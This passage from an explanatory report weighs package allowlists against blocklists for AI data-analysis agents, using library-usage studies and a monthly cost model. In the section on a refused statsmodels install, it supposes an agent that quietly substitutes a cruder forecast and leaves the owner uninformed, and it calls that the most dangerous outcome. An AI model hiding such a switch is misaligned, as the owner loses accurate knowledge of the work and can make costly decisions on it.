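An install allowlist with pinned hashes would keep out that release until somebody approved it. A cooldown might help less here than against credential theft, because people could take much longer to notice slightly wrong numbers. Before approving a new release, the operator could run it on old sales data and compare the results with the previous version's, but malware set to activate on a certain date could pass that test. The operator could also check important forecasts with a second library, such as scikit-learn. However, statsmodels and scikit-learn both depend on numpy, so a hijacked numpy release could corrupt both results.

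## What does each approach cost a data-analysis agent?

An allowlist with pinned hashes would keep out a hijacked release of statsmodels, but it also keeps out harmless packages that somebody needs. Each of those refusals takes up the model's time, a person's time or both. A blocklist refuses few packages, and most of the damage comes from harmful packages it misses. How the two compare depends partly on how many libraries the agents use.

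### How many libraries cover most analyses?

The largest counts of the libraries analysts import come from notebooks, files that combine code, charts and notes. *Data Science through the looking glass and what we found there* (2019) analysed more than six million public Python notebooks on GitHub. A list of the ten most-used libraries would have covered about 40% of them, and a list of the top 100 about 75%. The notebooks used 116,400 different libraries in all, and the remaining quarter each needed at least one from outside the top 100. The later published version, *Data Science Through the Looking Glass* by Psallidas, Zhu and colleagues, extended the sample to more than eight million notebooks.

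The share of notebooks that can run grows slowly as an allowlist expands, because each notebook needs every library it imports. JetBrains (2020), which makes programming tools, found NumPy in 60% of notebooks, and pandas and Matplotlib in 47%. An allowlist with all three can still cause a notebook to fail if the notebook imports another library that isn't on the list.

The 2019 figures can be used to estimate coverage for other list sizes. Going from 10 libraries to 100 added 35 percentage points. If coverage rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase, a list of n libraries covers roughly

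40 + 35 × log₁₀(n/10)

per cent of notebooks. The estimate for 200 is probably too high, because coverage has to level off before it reaches 100%.

| Libraries on the list | Notebooks covered | Gain for each library added since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 40%, measured | 4 points |
| 50 | About 64%, estimated | 0.6 points |
| 100 | About 75%, measured | 0.2 points |
| 200 | 75% to 86%, estimated | At most 0.1 points |

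An operator therefore gains much less from reviewing the 200th library than from reviewing the 20th. Transitive dependencies also mean that the allowlist needs more entries than the table suggests. In Vangala and Malik's Python projects, pip installed about twice as many packages as the agents had declared, even though the prompt had asked them to list transitive dependencies too. Libraries often share dependencies such as numpy, so a long allowlist may need less than twice as many entries.

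These notebooks date from 2019 or earlier, and people wrote them for many purposes, including machine learning research. A model that writes business reports may need far fewer libraries.

### Which libraries do models choose?

Models seem to use a narrower range of libraries than people do. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 525 tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of Python programming problems. They excluded any task whose description named an external library used in the reference solution, told the models to use an external library, and collected three answers per task. Each model used only 32 to 39 different libraries across all its answers, and NumPy, pandas and Matplotlib were the top three for every model.

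An allowlist of 40 libraries could thus have covered all the requests from any one of these models. But different models might need different lists, and the study used old models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its tasks were also short and self-contained.

According to *Skill Retrieval Augmentation for Agentic AI* (2026), the full BigCodeBench covers 139 libraries, including some from Python's standard library, and its tasks use an average of 2.8 each. Small gaps in an allowlist matter more when a task needs several libraries. If each library had an independent 95% chance of being available, a task that needed 2.8 libraries would have all of them only about 87% of the time.

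Some benchmarks make a short allowlist look better than it is. *DSCodeBench* (2025) has 1,000 data-science problems built around ten libraries, including NumPy, pandas, SciPy and scikit-learn. An allowlist of those ten would cover all the benchmark's main libraries, but only because its developers chose them. Statsmodels isn't among them, so the shop owner's forecast would still fail.

Coding agents that work on real projects use many more libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 7,190 changes that coding agents proposed to Python projects and found imports of 948 external libraries. The changes were spread over 530 projects, many of which already had libraries of their own. Few of the changes seem to have involved data analysis. The testing tool pytest appeared in 812 of them and pandas in 60. A single company would probably see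 a small part of this variety.

Only 2.8% of the Python changes added a new dependency, but those 200 changes brought in 552 different packages. Much of the variety came from a few changes that set up whole new projects. An allowlist's reviewers might similarly get few requests for long periods and then a dozen packages to review at once.

An operator also can't build the list from one trial run. Vangala and Malik ran Claude Code three times on each of their fifty tasks, and it never declared the same set of dependencies in all three runs. Across the three runs of a Python task, it declared an average of 5.5 different packages, of which only 0.2 appeared every time. Vangala and Malik conclude that security approvals for one run do not carry over to the next. This should be less of a problem for a list shared across all tasks, since an agent may be choosing different combinations from the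 same pool of packages, but the operator would need logs from many runs to identify that pool.

Agents request some packages they don't need. On tasks that Vangala and Malik judged solvable with the standard library alone, Claude Code declared an external package 91.8% of the time, averaged over four languages. Refusing one of those packages makes the agent retry but removes nothing the task requires.

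### A refusal in the sales forecast

Suppose the operator's allowlist contains pandas, numpy and scikit-learn, but not statsmodels. When the installation check refuses statsmodels, the agent's software sends the whole conversation back to the model, which writes another script.

The retry itself is cheap. AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. If the conversation is 8,000 tokens long and the new script takes 1,500, then at assumed prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the retry costs

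8,000 × $0.000003 + 1,500 × $0.000015 = $0.0465

or about 5 cents. Most repairs in Vangala and Malik's study took one to three attempts, which would come to 15 cents at most.

The delay is usually small too. The models that Al Awad and colleagues tested took less than a second to write a short piece of analysis code. At Pigment, a new production sandbox starts in one or two seconds, and a whole analysis takes about 25. But Blondel and colleagues achieved that speed by paying for spare sandboxes that run all the time. Without them, a new sandbox could be delayed 8 to 12 seconds while its software image downloaded, and more than 30 seconds if the cluster had to add a machine.

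What the model does after the refusal matters more than the price of the retry:

- It might use scikit-learn to predict each week's sales from earlier weeks and the time of year, which could work as well as statsmodels.
- It might write its own version of a statistical forecasting method with numpy. Nobody would have tested that code, and it might mishandle a week with missing sales.
- It might take the average of the last 13 weeks and repeat it for the next 13.
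- It might stop and tell the owner that it needs statsmodels.

The simple average is the most dangerous choice if the owner doesn't know the model used it. Suppose the coming quarter includes Christmas and customers will want 13,000 items. A seasonal forecast would have predicted that, but the previous quarter's average is 10,000. The owner orders 10,000 and misses 3,000 sales, losing $12,000 in profit at $4 each.

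If the agent had stopped instead, getting statsmodels approved might have taken someone an hour and cost perhaps $80. On these invented figures, an undisclosed switch is worse than stopping with an error if it has more than a 0.7% chance of causing the $12,000 loss. The owner can respond to an error message but has no reason to ask for help when a chart looks plausible. Al Awad and colleagues similarly argue for accepting some failed tasks because non-technical users may not notice silent errors.

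The agent's software can reduce this danger by attaching the log of refused packages to the answer. The owner would then see that the agent's request for statsmodels was refused, even if the model left this out. Relying on the model to disclose the switch is a weaker safeguard, because the model may not identify the new method as worse.

### How often do restrictions stop an analysis?

Al Awad and colleagues tested their agent, Talk2Data, on 48 tasks with each of five models. The sandbox permitted only approved libraries and blocked access to files and the network. Eight of the 240 runs (about 3%) ended in an execution error, with one to three errors per model. An execution error means that the sandbox blocked the code or the code failed for another reason.

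At least one error was a clear false rejection. The user had asked for a chart based on principal component analysis, a standard method for summarising many columns in a few, and the task failed because the sandbox blocked the import from scikit-learn. The largest model had two errors, both from ambitious code that went beyond what the sandbox allowed. More capable models might therefore be blocked by an allowlist more often, though a difference of one task is far too small to show this.

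Analyses also fail where nobody restricts packages, so an operator who blames the allowlist for every failed import will overestimate how many failures it causes. Vangala and colleagues asked three coding agents for 300 projects in three languages and tried to run each with only the dependencies that the agent had declared. Of the 120 Python projects, 107 ran the first time. Across all three languages, missing dependencies caused about ten of the 95 failures (10.5%), and most of the others came from mistakes in the code. Debugging a failed project by hand took 15 minutes on average.

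The lowest published rejection rate comes from a very strict allowlist. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes DrugClaw, an agent that answers questions about medicines, such as which side effects people have reported. Its model writes short Python programs that fetch records from drug databases. The programs may import only four standard-library modules: `json`, `math`, `re` and `statistics`. A syntax-tree check also bans `while` loops, class definitions and several other parts of the language. Together, these rules rejected fewer than 1% of the programs, so the import allowlist alone may have stopped even fewer.

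DrugClaw's programs rarely need to import anything else. Developers have already written a retrieval function for each database, so the model only has to call it and filter or summarise the records. The forecasting script would fail DrugClaw's check because its first line imports pandas.

General data analysis is much more varied. *AgenticDataBench* (2026) contains 344 tasks, including 102 real ones from the Chinese technology company Ant Group. The average task comes with 493 MB of data and takes about 114 lines of code. The benchmark divides the work into 433 skills, and the average task needs 23.5 of them. Four modules would be far too few for most of these tasks, so DrugClaw's 1% is weak evidence of how a short list would perform there.

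DrugClaw also has a fallback when the check rejects a program. It calls the database's own retrieval function with the original question and logs the failure without telling the user. This is fairly safe because the records still come from the same database, but there is no equivalent fallback for a rejected sales forecast.

A different fallback, in DrugClaw, gives some idea of how much a poorer substitute can lower quality. In one of its modes, the agent searches the web when the databases don't provide enough evidence, which happened for 894 of 3,772 questions. About 62% of the citations in those answers matched the reference evidence, compared with 88% in the rest. Wang and colleagues calculated that giving no citations for those questions would have raised the overall figure from 85% to 88%. The questions that triggered the web search were harder, which probably explains part of the gap,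 and no import rule was involved. But the result fits the sales example, where a substitute also kept the work going and lowered its quality.

### The work an allowlist creates for people

Someone has to review each requested package, its dependencies, its authors and the modules it supplies. The first few dozen reviews are the most useful because they cover the libraries that most analyses need. Later requests tend to be for obscure packages, which take longer to judge and help fewer users.

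Approved packages also need updates. If a list has 100 packages and each gets a new version every two months, the reviewer has about 50 new versions to check each month. Reviewing them in a monthly batch saves time because the reviewer can resolve the dependencies and run the tests once. But urgent security fixes can't wait for the batch.

Meanwhile, the person who asked for the package is waiting. An analyst may be able to work on something else for an hour, but after two days the answer may no longer be useful.

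Some users will bypass the rule, as flair's developers did with PyTorch's restricted loader. The shop owner could copy the sales file to a laptop and run the script there with unrestricted installs, or upload the file to a personal account with another AI company. The operator would then lose the sandbox and the logs as well as the allowlist. Workarounds don't appear in the operator's records, so a fall in package requests could mean that the list is good or that people have stopped using the system.

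### The work a blocklist creates

An operator can download OSV's malware records automatically, so a package blocklist needs little routine work beyond checking that updates arrive and that no false record blocks a legitimate package such as pandas. A module blocklist needs more work. Blondel and colleagues write that rules like theirs, which search code for forbidden patterns, "require continuous hardening" as people find new ways past them.

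People must also review harmless packages that a scanner flags by mistake. GuardDog flagged 2.5% of the harmless packages in the npm test described earlier. If the rate on PyPI were similar and agents used 100 different packages, someone would have to review two or three false alarms, and users would wait for the result as they do under an allowlist.

Cleaning up after a blocklist misses a malicious package is the largest expense and the hardest to predict. The operator has to find every run that installed the package, replace any credentials it could have read, rebuild the sandboxes and work out whether data left the system. Analyses that used the package may need to be run again. If the package could reach customers' data, the operator may have to notify them. Much of this depends on a log of which package versions each run installed. A blocklist works without one, so an operator can easily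 neglect to keep it.

### A monthly cost model

The following model compares an allowlist of 50 libraries with a blocklist based on OSV and a scanner. In this model, agents run 2,000 analyses a month, each with one request to install a package, and staff time costs $80 an hour. Five percent of requests are for real, harmless packages that aren't on the allowlist. That rate is somewhat above Talk2Data's error rate and far below the 36% of notebooks that a list of 50 would fail to cover.

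Of the 100 refusals, 10 lead to a request for review, and in most of the others the model finds an adequate substitute. Two end in a worse answer that nobody notices, which costs $100 on average. The 15 minutes lost per request is the average debugging time that Vangala and colleagues found. The other figures are assumptions that an operator should replace with real ones.

| Monthly cost | Allowlist | Blocklist |
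|---|---|---|
| Setting up the rule, spread over a year | 25 hours in total: $167 | 3 hours in total: $20 |
| Updates | 4 hours: $320 | 1 hour: $80 |
| Reviews, 30 minutes each | 10: $400 | 2: $80 |
| Users' lost time, 15 minutes per review | 10: $200 | 2: $40 |
| Model retries, 5 cents each | 100: $5 | 2: $0.10 |
| Unnoticed worse answers, $100 each | 2: $200 | None |
| Total before security incidents | $1,292 | $220 |

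The allowlist costs $1,072 more each month. It pays for itself if it prevents incidents that would cost more than that on average. Let q be the number of extra malicious installs per month under the blocklist, and D the average cost of one. The break-even point is

q × D = $1,072

The earlier estimate for invented package names gives a rough value for q. With the same rates of invention (5%), registration (1.1%) and malware (one in 25), 2,000 requests give

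q = 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.011 × 0.04 = 0.044

which is about one malicious install every two years. The allowlist is then cheaper if an incident costs more than about $24,000. If the agents do mostly routine work and invent only 0.5% of names, q falls to 0.0044, or one install in 19 years, and the break-even cost rises to about $244,000.

Neither value of q counts hijacked releases or malicious packages with misleading names, though an allowlist with exact versions would also block most of these. Counting them would lower the break-even cost. A waiting period for new releases would raise it again, because the blocklist would catch more malware before anyone installed it.

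The result is most sensitive to the unnoticed worse answers. If one of the two were the shop owner's $12,000 mistake every month, the break-even cost at the higher value of q would rise from $24,000 to about $295,000. If the software prevented both by showing users every refusal, the break-even cost would fall to about $20,000. An operator can probably improve an allowlist's value more by reporting refusals clearly than by reviewing packages slightly faster.

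The number of analyses matters too, because one approval covers every later run. Suppose the agents run 20,000 analyses a month. Retries, worse answers and malicious installs all increase tenfold, but reviews only double, since many requests are for packages already reviewed. At the higher rate of invented names, the break-even cost drops to about $7,700. A small team with varied questions gets much less from each review.

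### Ways to make an allowlist cheaper

The simplest saving is to give the model the list in advance, so it can plan the forecast around the available libraries instead of running into the limits one error at a time. Fifty package names take up roughly 200 tokens, so including them in 2,000 analyses a month would cost about $1.20 at the assumed price. The list should also give import names.

Evidence is mixed on whether models follow such instructions. Detailed instructions helped Bagmar and Saraf's agents catch hidden registries, but Pigment found no wording that stopped its model from writing import statements. Pigment's rule was unusual because it banned import lines even for permitted libraries. An ordinary list of permitted packages may be easier to follow, but the operator should still enforce it outside the model.

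Showing the model the allowlist can also hide the list's drawbacks. If the list shows that statsmodels is unavailable, the model may use the simple average from the start, and the log will contain no refusal. The prompt should therefore ask the model to name any unlisted package it would otherwise have used, and the software should record the answer.

**A quick request path** reduces waiting and workarounds. When the check refuses a package, the agent's software can file a request with the package's name, the script that needed it and the full set of dependencies. If an automatic check like Bagmar and Saraf's screens the request first, the reviewer gets a package that exists and has a stated use, and the user can see when to expect a decision.

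In the cost model, cutting each review to 15 minutes and the user's lost time to 5 minutes would save $333 a month. This figure is calculated from assumed times, and none of the studies above timed such a process.

**Separate lists for different kinds of data** let the operator spend the most review time where an incident would do the most harm. One possible arrangement has three levels.

| Data in the sandbox | Packages the agent may install | How a new package gets in |
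|---|---|---|
| Public data only | Anything on PyPI except known malware | An automatic check |
| Ordinary business data, such as the sales file | About 200 reviewed libraries and their dependencies | A review the same day |
| Medical records or other highly sensitive data | About 50 libraries in a fixed image | A scheduled review and a new image |

If four of the ten monthly requests came from work on public data, the operator would save $240 in reviews and lost time. The saving depends on how much of the work uses only public data, which varies widely between organisations.

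Separate lists add work because somebody has to classify the data, and people make mistakes. A user might start with public weather records and later upload the private sales file. If the agent kept using the same sandbox, that file would be in it with packages that nobody had reviewed. The software would have to start a new sandbox with the stricter list before accepting the file.

**Open installs** make the most financial sense when the sandbox contains nothing worth stealing. If a malicious package could only force the operator to discard the sandbox and repeat an analysis, an incident might cost $500, and the allowlist in the cost model would have to prevent more than two incidents a month to pay for itself. This holds only if the sandbox has no credentials, no access to internal services and no later use for private work. A malicious package could still falsify the results or use the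 sandbox to attack other computers, so the operator still has to repeat important analyses with reviewed packages and limit outgoing connections.

An open sandbox can also save reviewers work on the stricter lists, because analysts can test a library before requesting it. An analyst could try the holiday calendar there with made-up sales figures and ask for a review only if it improved the forecast.
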